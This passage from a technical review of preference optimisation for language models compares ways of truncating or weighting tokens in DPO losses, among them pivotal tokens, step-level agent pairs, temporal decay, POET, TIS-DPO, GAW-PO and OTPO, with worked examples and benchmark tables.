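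The standard method already gave later tokens less weight, multiplying the weight by 0.8 at each successive position. If the first rejection comes at position 4 of a 16-token block, that token gets about a fifth of the total weight on the block's rejected tokens. Removing this decay lowered the accepted length on MATH-500 from 6.57 to 6.18, which suggests that later tokens do harm at full weight. But a decay factor of 0.95, which is close to no decay, gave 6.58. Such a sharp drop between 0.95 and 1 is hard to explain, so the result without decay may be unreliable.

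This experiment had no preference pairs. The target model supplied a full distribution at every position, so the loss never had to divide one label among many tokens. Accepted length also excludes everything after the first rejection, so later tokens rarely affect it. In an ordinary answer, people read the text that follows a mistake, and the model may still correct itself there.

### Comparisons with the same data and compute

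Few of these experiments change only the part of the output that enters the loss:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Abdin and colleagues: pivotal or full-length pairs | starting model | questions, number of pairs, source of the outputs, labels |
| Lai and colleagues: before and after Step-DPO | starting model | amount of training |
| Hwang and colleagues: first pit or complete outputs | questions, starting model, nearly the same number of pairs | accepted text, shared prefix |
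| Hwang and colleagues: with or without steps after the pit | prompts, accepted text, starting model | nothing else in the data |
| Lei and colleagues: first or all rejected tokens | training data, loss on accepted tokens | nothing else, but no preference pairs |

Self-Explore uses nearly the same amount of compute as ordinary DPO. For DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K, the whole-output dataset had 38,872 pairs and the converted one had 38,618. Hwang and colleagues report that the full procedure for Mistral took 38.5 GPU hours with ordinary DPO and 41.2 with Self-Explore, including the search for pits. A search with 64 completions per prefix would have taken far more compute than one with four.

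Even with identical data, a truncated loss with the same $\beta$ applies a stronger gradient to each remaining token. Hwang and colleagues searched over learning rates, which corrects for part of this difference. A stricter test of the steps after the pit would also tune $\beta$ separately for each version of the loss and train with several random seeds.

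## What is lost when the rest of the rejected output is ignored

Cutting a rejected output at its mistake usually discards most of its text. The case for doing so is an argument about what the trained model will write:

1. Training on the divergent token makes the wrong turn rare.
2. A model that rarely takes the wrong turn rarely reaches the text after it.
3. Improving the model's behaviour in text it rarely reaches does little good.

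On this argument, penalising the suffix is wasted effort, because a model that reliably writes "102" after "17 × 6 =" gains little from training on what follows "112".

Ignoring the rest of the rejected output loses less as the wrong turn becomes rarer. Let $q$ be the probability of the wrong turn and $r$ the model's chance of recovering from it. Raising $r$ by $\Delta r$ raises the success rate by $q\,\Delta r$. When $q$ is 0.5, raising $r$ from 2% to 90% adds 44 percentage points to the success rate. Once training has cut $q$ to 0.05, the same improvement in $r$ adds only 4.4 points.

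The argument also leaves out the effect of shared parameters. Penalising the text after the divergence can change what the model writes in other contexts. If that text contains correct addition, the penalty can make the model worse at addition elsewhere, but it could help if the text has a general fault, such as rudeness.

### A second error behind the first

Suppose the rejected output is "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 118", which gets both the product and the sum wrong. If the loss stops at "112", it leaves out the second error, "118". A model trained on a fixed dataset of only such pairs would learn to correct the product but get no training on the sum, and it could go on to write "102 + 5 = 108".

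A sampled dataset usually contains some outputs with only the second error. Suppose the model gets the product wrong half the time and the sum wrong 20% of the time, independently. One round of training on truncated pairs then cuts the product error to 5% and leaves the sum error unchanged:

| Output | Share before training | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 40% | 76% |
| Only the product wrong | 40% | 4% |
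| Only the sum wrong | 10% | 19% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 1% |

Before training, half of the wrong sums come after a wrong product, so truncation excludes them from training. With a fixed dataset, they stay excluded however long training continues. If the designer samples new outputs after the first round, 95% of the wrong sums follow a correct product and the second round can train on them, but this is slow, as early update was in parsing.

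The whole-output loss includes "118", but the model may not learn much from it. After "112 + 5 =", the model writes "117" 80% of the time and "118" 20% of the time, and a judge of final answers rejects both outputs. The loss therefore penalises the correct sum four times as often as the wrong one. Each penalty on "117" lowers the raw score of "117" by 0.2 units, and each penalty on "118" raises that same score by 0.8. Weighted by frequency, these changes are −0.16 and +0.16, which cancel.

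The same cancellation occurs at any prefix from which every output is rejected. If the model writes token $z$ with probability $p_z$ and every penalty has the same coefficient, the average push is proportional to

$$\sum_z p_z\,\nabla_\theta\log p_z=\nabla_\theta\sum_z p_z=0$$

This is exact only at the start of training, on outputs sampled from the model itself. Later, if the dataset stays fixed, the penalties tend to amplify any change that has already occurred at that prefix, good or bad. So when the judge sees only final answers, truncation loses less information about the second error than it seems to.

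Learning about the sum requires feedback that distinguishes "117" from "118". A judge could check whether each step is correct given the numbers it uses, or a program could correct the product and let the model continue from "102", much as LaSO does in parsing. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) instead splits a preference between two complete trajectories into several comparisons at matched states. According to the paper, the steps of two trajectories don't directly correspond, so matching them takes extra work. In the worked pair, "112 + 5" and "102 + 5" play the same role but are different sums.

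### Learning to repair a mistake

Long outputs often contain errors even when each step rarely goes wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, 63% of 100-step outputs contain at least one. A model that never recovers from an error therefore succeeds 37% of the time, and repairing half of its errors would raise that to 61%. Designers of models that produce long outputs therefore have good reason to train them on what to do after a mistake.

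The suffix of an ordinary rejected output is poor material for teaching a model to correct mistakes, because it contains no correction to imitate. Penalising it can also discourage corrections. If the rejected output reads "17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 108", whole-output DPO lowers the probability of the successful correction as well as the wrong final sum. In a better pair, both outputs contain the mistake and only the accepted one corrects it, so even a truncated loss can teach the correction.

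Training on corrected mistakes can improve a model's accuracy. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style mathematics problems with a program and inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed immediately by its correction. Models trained from scratch on this text reached 94% accuracy on hard problems, against 78% for models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free text. Leaving the wrong steps out of the loss was unnecessary. The models wrote mostly correct solutions even when about half of the steps in their training data had an inserted error.

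Teaching a model to correct errors was much harder after it had been trained only on error-free text. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned such a model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, it did not improve significantly. Updating all the parameters did work, given enough data. Error detection was far easier to add, since a very small update produced a detector with over 99% accuracy.

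*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also found that correcting an error was harder than recognising it. After fine-tuning on inserted errors and corrections, a Qwen2.5 model sometimes recognised a mistake and then repeated it (an illustrative case would be "17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 112"). On multiplication, giving the recognition and correction tokens up to twice the normal weight made little difference.

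*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples that began off topic, acknowledged the error and then answered properly, masking the off-topic opening so that the loss covered only the correction. As the share of these examples rose, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. During testing, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to push it off topic, which may have limited how good the corrections could be. The researchers also caution that they tried only one training recipe.

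Models already seem to have some ability to repair mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into partial solutions and found some recovery in every model tested, including models not advertised as trained to correct themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is how often models leave an error uncorrected in their own output when they can correct it in text from elsewhere. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, so the paper concludes that the ability is latent. It links the blind spot to training data that contains few words like "Wait".

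These studies don't compare truncated and whole-output preference losses, so it remains unclear which does more harm to self-correction. They do suggest that a model needs to see successful corrections to learn to repair its errors, and neither loss provides these if the dataset lacks them. A designer can also teach reasoning and self-correction in separate stages. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) begins with preference training on individual steps, then trains the model to flag a wrong step and replace it, on the hypothesis that better steps make a stronger basis for corrections.

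### Preferences without a location

Often a judge prefers one output for its length, tone, completeness or consistency. A loss restricted to the first differing token can learn something useful from such a pair, but only if that token happens to influence the quality in question. In these invented examples, the prompt asks for 17 × 6 + 5 and, in the first row, also whether the result is prime:

| Preference | Accepted output | Rejected output | What the loss learns |
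|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It is 107, which is prime. | It is 107. | to write a comma instead of a full stop, and so to continue |
| Length | 107. | It is 107. To see why, start with … | to open with the number |
| Tone | Good question! It is 107. | 107, obviously. | to open with "Good", but nothing about "obviously" |
| Consistency | 17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107. The answer is 107. | 6 × 17 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107. The answer is 117. | to write 17 before 6 |

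The completeness pair works because the outputs match up to the omission. If the accepted output had begun "The result is 107", the loss would have compared "The" with "It". In the last row, the first token to contradict the text before it is "117", which comes long after the outputs first differ. A judge looking for the first error could find this token.

Length and tone are harder to train with truncated pairs because they depend on many small choices. If a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, its answers average ten sentences. Halving that length requires raising the chance to 20% after every sentence, but a truncated pair trains only one choice. Training the opening can sometimes be enough, because a model that begins with "107" may be less likely to add an explanation.

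Pivotal Token Search can miss a preference that builds up gradually over many tokens. Suppose the chance that a judge likes an output falls from 0.5 to 0 over 50 tokens, by 0.01 at each. With a threshold of 0.2, the search splits the output into halves, which each lower the chance by 0.25, and then into quarters, which each lower it by about 0.125. These last changes are below the threshold, so the search drops every quarter and finds no pivotal token.

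Whole-output pairs suit these preferences better, which may be why they beat pivotal pairs on ArenaHard in the phi-4 experiments. However, a model trained on them also learns any accidental preference for length in the data. *TriPhysBench* (2026) keeps both complete solutions in the loss but picks the preferred one by correctness and solution quality, without using length as a criterion.

### Whole trajectories and single actions

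Software agents provide a more direct comparison. An agent's trajectory alternates between its own actions and the environment's responses, so it divides naturally at each action. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which applies DPO to complete trajectories. The agent, usually Llama-2-7B-Chat, first learns to imitate expert trajectories. It then attempts each training task, and its failures become rejected outputs paired with the expert's successes.

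They also tested a version with true suffix truncation. The agent followed the expert up to some step, chose the next action itself and continued to the end. The action that led to the lower final reward became the rejected output, and the loss covered only the two actions. The results are average rewards, out of 100, on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that matches a description:

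| Pairs | Learning rate | β | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised agent) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single actions | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single actions | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

The single-action loss lowered the agent's score below the untrained chat model's 17.9. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ prevented the collapse, but the agent still did not improve. Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were the problem, because they had judged each action by the final reward of a single attempt.

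The labels were probably biased as well as noisy. The expert trajectories were selected for success, so the expert's action was nearly always preferred. If the agent chose an equally good action but failed later in 40% of attempts, that action would be penalised in those attempts and hardly ever rewarded in the rest. In one example, the supervised agent bought a hair treatment without selecting the requested option. If it had diverged from the expert earlier by using a different but sensible search query, the later purchase would have made that query the rejected action. A whole-trajectory loss would at least have included the faulty purchase, but a pair cut at the query would leave it out.

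The experiment therefore shows how badly truncation can fail with poor labels, but gives little evidence about truncation with good ones. Self-Explore, which sampled several continuations from each step, had better results in mathematics with a truncated rejected output.

### Better labels, but the same long suffix

Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR), introduced by Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, bases its labels on the value of each action, estimated from five rollouts. It keeps a pair when the agent's action has a sufficiently lower value than the expert's and the agent's attempt ends with a lower reward. On WebShop, the order within the resulting pairs agreed with a hand-written scoring rule up to 82% of the time.

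They call one of their losses "step-DPO", but it compares everything from the chosen action to the end of the trajectory. IPR therefore selects the branching point and keeps the suffix. The full loss adds two more terms, DPO on complete trajectories and supervised training on the expert's. With Llama-2-7B, IPR averaged 69.4 over three sets of tasks, compared with 66.4 for ETO. Removing each term in turn gave these scores:

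| Loss | WebShop | InterCodeSQL (database queries) | ALFWorld (household tasks, new rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without DPO on complete trajectories | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without DPO from the branching point | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without the supervised term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The pairs that branch at a located mistake contributed more than the complete trajectories, but both contributed less than the supervised term. Xiong and colleagues added that term because DPO controls only the difference between two outputs, which is a problem when correct actions are scarce. ETO's single-action experiment had no such term, which may be another reason it collapsed.

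IPR and ETO both sample new attempts after each round, which a truncated loss would also need to do to reach later errors. IPR's WebShop score rose from 63.6 after one round to 71.3 after four, then fell to 68.1 after a fifth. ETO improved for two rounds on WebShop but for only one on ALFWorld, where the second round left it below the supervised agent. Both teams suggest that the cause is overfitting to a small, fixed set of tasks. Fresh sampling could therefore stop helping before it reaches the later mistakes in a long task, unless the designer also adds new tasks.

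### Groups of actions

Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) adds a unit between the whole trajectory and the single step. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that trajectory-level DPO is too coarse and that step-level DPO is "often too myopic". In their example, an agent fetching an apple from a fridge must walk there, open the door and take the apple. They argue that rewarding any one of these actions in isolation can't capture the value of the sequence.

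The charge of short-sightedness doesn't fit the methods very well. The step-level loss Gao and colleagues use is IPR's, which covers the rest of the trajectory. Even a loss on one action can reflect distant consequences if its label comes from rollouts to the end of the task. Opening the fridge, for example, would have a high value because the agent usually takes the apple next. Gao and colleagues argue more convincingly in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that step-level DPO can be noisy and inefficient when rollouts are limited.

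HPL divides each expert trajectory into groups of actions. For each group, the reference model generates a rejected group of the same length from the same starting point. The loss stops at the end of the group, so it is a form of suffix truncation with a wider window. HPL adds this loss to supervised training, trajectory-level DPO and IPR's step-level loss. It introduces the pairs in order of difficulty, starting with pairs of short groups whose values differ widely, as estimated from five rollouts.

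The table gives average scores over the same three environments, with three training runs per method:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 52.01 | 60.93 |
| ETO | 55.43 | 63.47 |
| IPR | 55.49 | 63.82 |
| HPL, three groups of equal length | 58.45 | 65.20 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.74 | 66.29 |
| HPL, cut where the model is uncertain | 56.95 | 66.93 |
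| HPL, sub-tasks identified by a language model | 59.44 | 67.28 |

IPR beat ETO by three points in the IPR paper but by at most 0.35 here, which is within the variation between runs. This is little improvement for the extra sampling, since IPR's step-level data on ALFWorld took about 750,000 model calls, compared with 30,000 for ETO.

HPL did better than both, but the group loss doesn't account for the whole gain. In a separate test with the larger model, training without the ordering by difficulty lowered the average from 67.81 to 65.30, only about 1.5 points above IPR's score in the main comparison. Gao and colleagues report that removing the group loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other DPO losses. They didn't train on groups alone, so the results support adding a truncated loss to a whole-trajectory loss, but not replacing one with the other.

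They also prove that groups of a suitable length can have much lower variance than both alternatives, with almost no extra bias. The theorem requires the group to be shorter than the trajectory, and its formula for the length depends on the discount on later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a tolerated bias of 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and their $\beta$ of 0.3, the formula gives a group of 637 actions. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 still gives 39 actions, but their ALFWorld tasks allow at most 30 turns. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the success of groups of three.

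*SP3O* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences between segments of behaviour, describes a trade-off in segment length. When a segment is very short, the judge has to guess what would happen after it, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error. Longer segments reduce the effect of that guess, but the same amount of behaviour then yields fewer pairs: 10,000 steps make 5,000 pairs of single steps but only 100 pairs of 50-step segments. The best length therefore depends on how well the judge can predict the rest of the output. One token may be enough to compare "102" with "112", because the rest is easy to predict, whereas an agent's search query may need several more actions before its value is clear.

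## Weighting tokens instead of cutting the sequence

A cut either keeps a token in the loss or removes it. A weight can also keep the tokens after a mistake in the loss but make them count for less. The designer then doesn't have to locate the mistake exactly, because tokens just outside the chosen position still have some influence.

### From the whole sequence to a single token

As with masks, the loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight, but that weight can now be any number from zero upwards. Ordinary DPO gives every token weight 1. The single-token loss used for phi-4 gives the two divergent tokens weight 1 and all other tokens weight 0. A simple schedule connects the two. When the shared prefix has $k$ tokens, the token at each later position $t$ gets weight $\gamma^{\,t-k-1}$. The divergent token in each response then has weight 1, and each token after it has $\gamma$ times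 the weight of the one before. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives DPO, and setting it to 0 gives the single-token loss.

The table uses the earlier rejected output, in which a divergent token of probability 0.3 precedes 50 suffix tokens of probability 0.8. It shows the share of the total push on the rejected tokens' raw scores that reaches the divergent token. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5. The last column shows its value after training has lowered every suffix token's log-probability by 1 without changing the divergent token's, with $\beta$ = 0.1.

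| γ | Share of the push on the divergent token | Factor that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.5% | 0.007 |
| 0.98 | 10% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.48 |
| 0 (single token) | 100% | 0.50 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the suffix can no longer nearly stop training on the mistake, but it still contributes to the loss. The schedule also penalises a mistake that follows a harmless first difference. If the rejected output begins "Certainly, 17 × 6 = 112" and the accepted one begins "Sure", the wrong product comes six tokens after the divergence and has weight 0.53, whereas the single-token loss would give it no weight.

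Weighting has a theoretical drawback. *GAW-PO* points out that a weighted sum of log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions, so the loss doesn't exactly optimise the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. As long as the weights are fixed, though, weighting simply multiplies each token's gradient by its weight.

### Temporal decay

The simplest way to weight tokens is by position. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, use $w_t=\gamma^t$ in both outputs, counting the first token of the output as position 0. They compared three chat models before and after DPO and found that the next-token distributions had changed most near the start of an output. Later tokens were already very predictable, with probabilities of up to 0.9, so the researchers expected more benefit from improving the early ones. However, DPO's larger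 changes near the start don't necessarily mean that training should focus there.

Benchmark scores are better evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. When each model was trained on pairs of its own outputs, decay raised this rate over DPO from 47.6% to 53.5% for Llama 3 8B, from 53.4% to 59.7% for Gemma 2 9B and from 53.3% to 62.1% for Mistral NeMo 12B. The best value of $\gamma$ was 0.98. Values above 1, which favour late tokens, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

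Decay also removes most of the effect of length. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, the weights in an output add up to less than 50, so outputs of 300 and 500 tokens have almost the same total. Shao and colleagues' results for SamPO partly test whether this explains the gains. SamPO corrects length bias by sampling tokens at random, which also equalises the totals, and it scored 47.2, 55.2 and 53.0 on the three models, close to DPO. Equal totals alone therefore don't explain the gains, although decay also made the total weight much smaller while $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 for both methods.

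Shao and colleagues compared several schedules too, one of which was a hard cut that kept only an opening fraction of each output:

| Schedule | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Power-law decay | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Hard cut | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Linear decay to zero | 54.5 | 59.4 |

The exponential scores match those of Gemma 2, for which DPO scored 53.4 and 56.7. The hard cut was therefore only slightly better than DPO, although the paper describes it as worse. Gradual weighting clearly beat truncation here, but the truncation depended only on position, not on where the outputs diverged.

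### Where the count should start

Counting from the start of the output causes trouble when the shared prefix is long. Both copies of a prefix token have the same weight, so they still cancel. Every remaining weight contains the factor $\gamma^k$, which can be taken outside the sum:

$$m_{\text{from start}}=\gamma^{k}\,m_{\text{from divergence}}$$

Counting from the start is therefore the same as counting from the divergence point with a smaller $\beta$. In the worked pair, the prefix has four tokens and $0.98^4$ is 0.92, so the difference is small. With a shared prefix of 90 tokens, the factor is 0.16, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 becomes 0.016. At the start of training, such a pair has about a sixth of the influence it would have if its outputs differed from the first token. With a prefix of 300 tokens, the factor is about 0.002 and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

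A long shared prefix often narrows down where the mistake is, so it doesn't make the pair less informative. The token count should therefore start at the divergence point. The main argument for counting from the start is that it reduces the influence of many near-identical pairs, which can cause likelihood displacement. But the size of that reduction depends on how late the pairs diverge, while the risk comes mainly from how similar the text is after that point.

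Shao and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because their pairs were independently sampled answers to open-ended instructions, and most of the pairs probably diverged within a few words.

### Equal-length truncation

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use an even simpler rule. Their method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer output to the length of the shorter one:

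$$w_t=\begin{cases}1 & t\le\min(T^+,T^-)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

POET ignores where the outputs diverge. It leaves the pair in the worked example unchanged, because both outputs have twelve tokens. Across a dataset it favours early positions, since nearly every pair includes the first 50 tokens but far fewer include the 500th.

The supporting proof assumes that the two outputs have about the same expected future reward at the cut. This assumption is unnecessary, because at DPO's optimum the scaled log-ratios up to any token already add up to the reward so far plus the change in expected future reward. But POET does need the judge's preference between the complete outputs to still hold after they are cut.

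To test this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the truncated output and used a reward model to compare the result with the shorter output. The original preference held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A cut can still remove the reason for the preference. Suppose the accepted output corrects itself with "17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 102", and the rejected output is the one from the worked pair. A cut after twelve tokens keeps "No, 17 × 6 =" but drops the corrected product.

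These are the results of adding POET to DPO:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 13.9 → 29.5 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 16.9 → 28.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 → 70.4 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.4 → 79.7 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The two Instruct models wrote shorter answers after POET, and their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by about five and four points. Xiao and colleagues attribute such falls to the judge's bias towards long answers. With SimPO, which already corrects for length, POET added only 1.6 to 5.8 points to the length-controlled win rate. Part of POET's much larger gain over DPO therefore probably comes from equalising the lengths.

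### Weights from other models

A schedule based on position gives the wrong "112" almost the same weight as the comma after it. A second model can supply weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, compare the probabilities that two opposed models give to each token. They train $\pi^+$ with DPO on the preference pairs and $\pi^-$ on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The weight is

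$$w_t=e^{\mu c_t}$$

where $c_t$ is the token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5, and $\mu$ is 1 for accepted tokens and −1 for rejected ones. Rejected tokens that $\pi^-$ favours count for more, up to a weight of 1.65, while those that $\pi^+$ favours count for as little as 0.22.

In the worked pair, suppose $\pi^+$ gives "112" a probability of 0.2 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.4. The difference in log-probability is −0.69, which the limit raises to −0.5, so "112" has weight 1.65. If both models give "117" a probability close to 1 after "112 + 5 =", its weight is about 1. The mistake, "112", then counts only about 1.65 times as much as its consequence, "117".

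These weights also stop the shared prefix from cancelling out in the loss. A prefix token with $c_t = 0.1$ has weight 1.11 in the accepted output and 0.90 in the rejected one, so training raises its probability.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about harmful requests. A safety classifier rated 96.7% of the TIS-DPO model's answers to harmful prompts as safe, compared with 74.4% for the DPO model. Training the two opposed models by supervised learning instead of DPO lowered the TIS-DPO figure to 89.6%. Replacing them with one model given two prompts, one asking for a harmless assistant and the other for a harmful one, lowered it to 75.9%.

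TIS-DPO's advantage over DPO was much smaller on other tasks. *GAW-PO* compared methods on mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, where TIS-DPO averaged 41.34 and DPO 41.02. A few words often make an answer unsafe, and DPO-trained models may identify such words more easily than a faulty step in a calculation.

cDPO, a method from 2024 that is unrelated to conservative DPO, applies a similar contrast to reasoning. One of its models learns from correct solutions and the other from incorrect ones, and the difference between them identifies critical tokens in a wrong solution.

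Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, select tokens outright. They train an "oracle" model with DPO on part of the dataset and score each token by its log-ratio between the oracle and the oracle's reference model. Their method, SePO, keeps the highest-scoring tokens of the accepted output and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one, typically 30% of each. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the selected positions and $\alpha$ is a scale, the loss is

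$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{|S^+|}\sum_{t\in S^+}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^+\mid x,y_{<t}^+)-\frac{\alpha}{|S^-|}\sum_{t\in S^-}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)\right)$$

SePO can select tokens anywhere in a response, so it can penalise two separate errors without penalising the correct text between them. The idea came from token rewards that GPT-4 assigned to an instruction-following dataset, where the top 35.6% of tokens in accepted outputs accounted for 80% of the total reward. Yang and colleagues report that SePO beat competing methods on three benchmarks, and that an oracle could select tokens for a model up to 16.8 times its size.

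A fixed 30% doesn't suit every pair. In the worked pair, it would select about four tokens from the rejected output, which contains only one mistake. In an answer that is rude throughout, it would still select only 30% of the tokens. A shared prefix token has the same score in both outputs, so it would rarely rank among the highest in one and the lowest in the other. If it is selected in only one output, the loss raises or lowers its probability with no offsetting effect from the other output.

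SparsePO (2024) learns its token masks instead of fixing them in advance. The derivative of the margin with respect to a rejected token's weight is $-\beta\ell_t^-$, so putting more weight on tokens whose probability has already fallen lowers the preference loss. A mask learned from this loss alone would tend to follow what the model has learnt, which may have nothing to do with the mistake, so the mask's weights need some limit.

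### Weights from gradients

GAW-PO asks what penalising a token would do to the accepted output. A token's gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more probable. If the gradient of a rejected token points the same way as that of the accepted output, penalising the token undoes part of what the model should learn. The method therefore lowers that token's weight:

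$$s_t=\max\!\left(\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\right),\qquad w_t^-=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Here $g_t^-$ is the rejected token's gradient, $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ is the gradient of the accepted output in the same pair, and $g^+_{\text{global}}$ is the average over all accepted outputs. All accepted tokens keep a weight of 1. In the worked pair, the gradients for "117" after "112 + 5 =" and "107" after "102 + 5 =" may well be similar, since both involve adding 5. If so, "117" would have a low weight.

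In *GAW-PO*'s examples, the weights are largest near where the rejected output departs from the correct answer. One prompt asked for a list of drug combinations in JSON and no other text, but the rejected output put the list in a code block. The block's opening marker had a high weight and its closing marker a lower one. The output also listed a gene, ASS1, as a drug, and the fragment "ASS" had a high weight while the "1" had a low one. In a chemistry answer, the fragment "acid" had a high weight where it was wrong and a low weight where it was correct. These are three selected examples, with no measurement across the dataset.

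The formula also limits how far the weights can differ. The normalised score lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has a small gradient and so a weight near 0.5. In the example with 50 suffix tokens, DPO gives the divergent token 6.5% of the total push. GAW-PO could raise that to at most 16%, if the divergent token had the highest possible weight and every suffix token had the lowest.

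A larger change is in the balance between the two outputs. The rejected weights averaged 0.489, so the penalty on the rejected output is about half as strong as the push on the accepted one. Shared prefix tokens therefore have a net upward coefficient of about 0.5, much as if the loss included a supervised term.

Olmo 3 7B, trained on about 209,000 pairs, averaged 41.99 over eleven benchmarks with GAW-PO and 41.02 with DPO. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high, which could explain a difference of this size. In a second experiment, both methods used the same learning rate and only $\beta$ varied. They performed similarly when $\beta$ was high. As it was lowered, DPO did best at around 0.02 and then collapsed, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at 0.002, above DPO's best score. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

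### Giving more weight to what the outputs share

OTPO (Optimal Transport-based token weighting for Preference Optimization) starts from the opposite intuition. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the content both answers share is probably what matters. If two answers to a question about the capital of France both name Paris, that part addresses the question, while remarks about art or famous writers are incidental.

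Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. OTPO treats each token's weight as material and the distance between two tokens' hidden embeddings, $M_{ij}$, as the cost of moving it. It looks for a plan $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount assigned to accepted token $i$ and rejected token $j$, that keeps $\sum_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij}$ low. Further terms spread the plan out and keep each token's total near 1. The weights are

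$$w_i^+=\sum_j\Gamma_{ij},\qquad w_j^-=\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}$$

The method then rescales the token weights so that each output's weights add up to the length of the shorter output. A token with a close counterpart in the other output therefore gets a higher weight.

OTPO's weighting is wasteful when the two outputs share a long prefix. Each prefix token has an identical counterpart at distance zero, so it tends to get a high weight, but its terms in the two outputs largely cancel. In the worked pair, the weights in each output add up to 12. If the four prefix tokens had a weight of 2 each, only 4 would remain for the other eight tokens. OTPO would then weaken the comparison that the judge made, as decay counted from the start does.

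OTPO and GAW-PO can give similar weights to tokens after the divergence. "102" and "112" follow the same text and play the same role, so their embeddings may be close. OTPO could then give both a high weight, although only one is correct.

### Uniform and random weights as controls

The table compares one main result for each of five methods with DPO's score. "Equal weights" means that all tokens in an output have the same weight.

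| Method | Model | Measure | DPO | Method | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal decay | Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 53.4 | 59.7 | – | – |
| POET | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.9 | 29.5 | – | – |
| TIS-DPO | Llama 2 7B | % of answers judged safe | 74.4 | 96.7 | 74.9 | 21 |
| GAW-PO, β = 0.002 | Olmo 3 7B | average of 11 benchmarks | collapsed | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
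| OTPO | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.14 | 53.37 | 52.60 | – |

The controls help explain how OTPO and GAW-PO can both improve on DPO despite their opposite intuitions. OTPO's control gave every token in the longer output the same reduced weight, so that both outputs had the same total weight. This alone produced 4.46 of the 5.23 points gained. The transport plan added the other 0.77, or about six of the 805 questions. When Li and colleagues kept the transport plan but let each output's total weight equal its length, the score was only 48.51.

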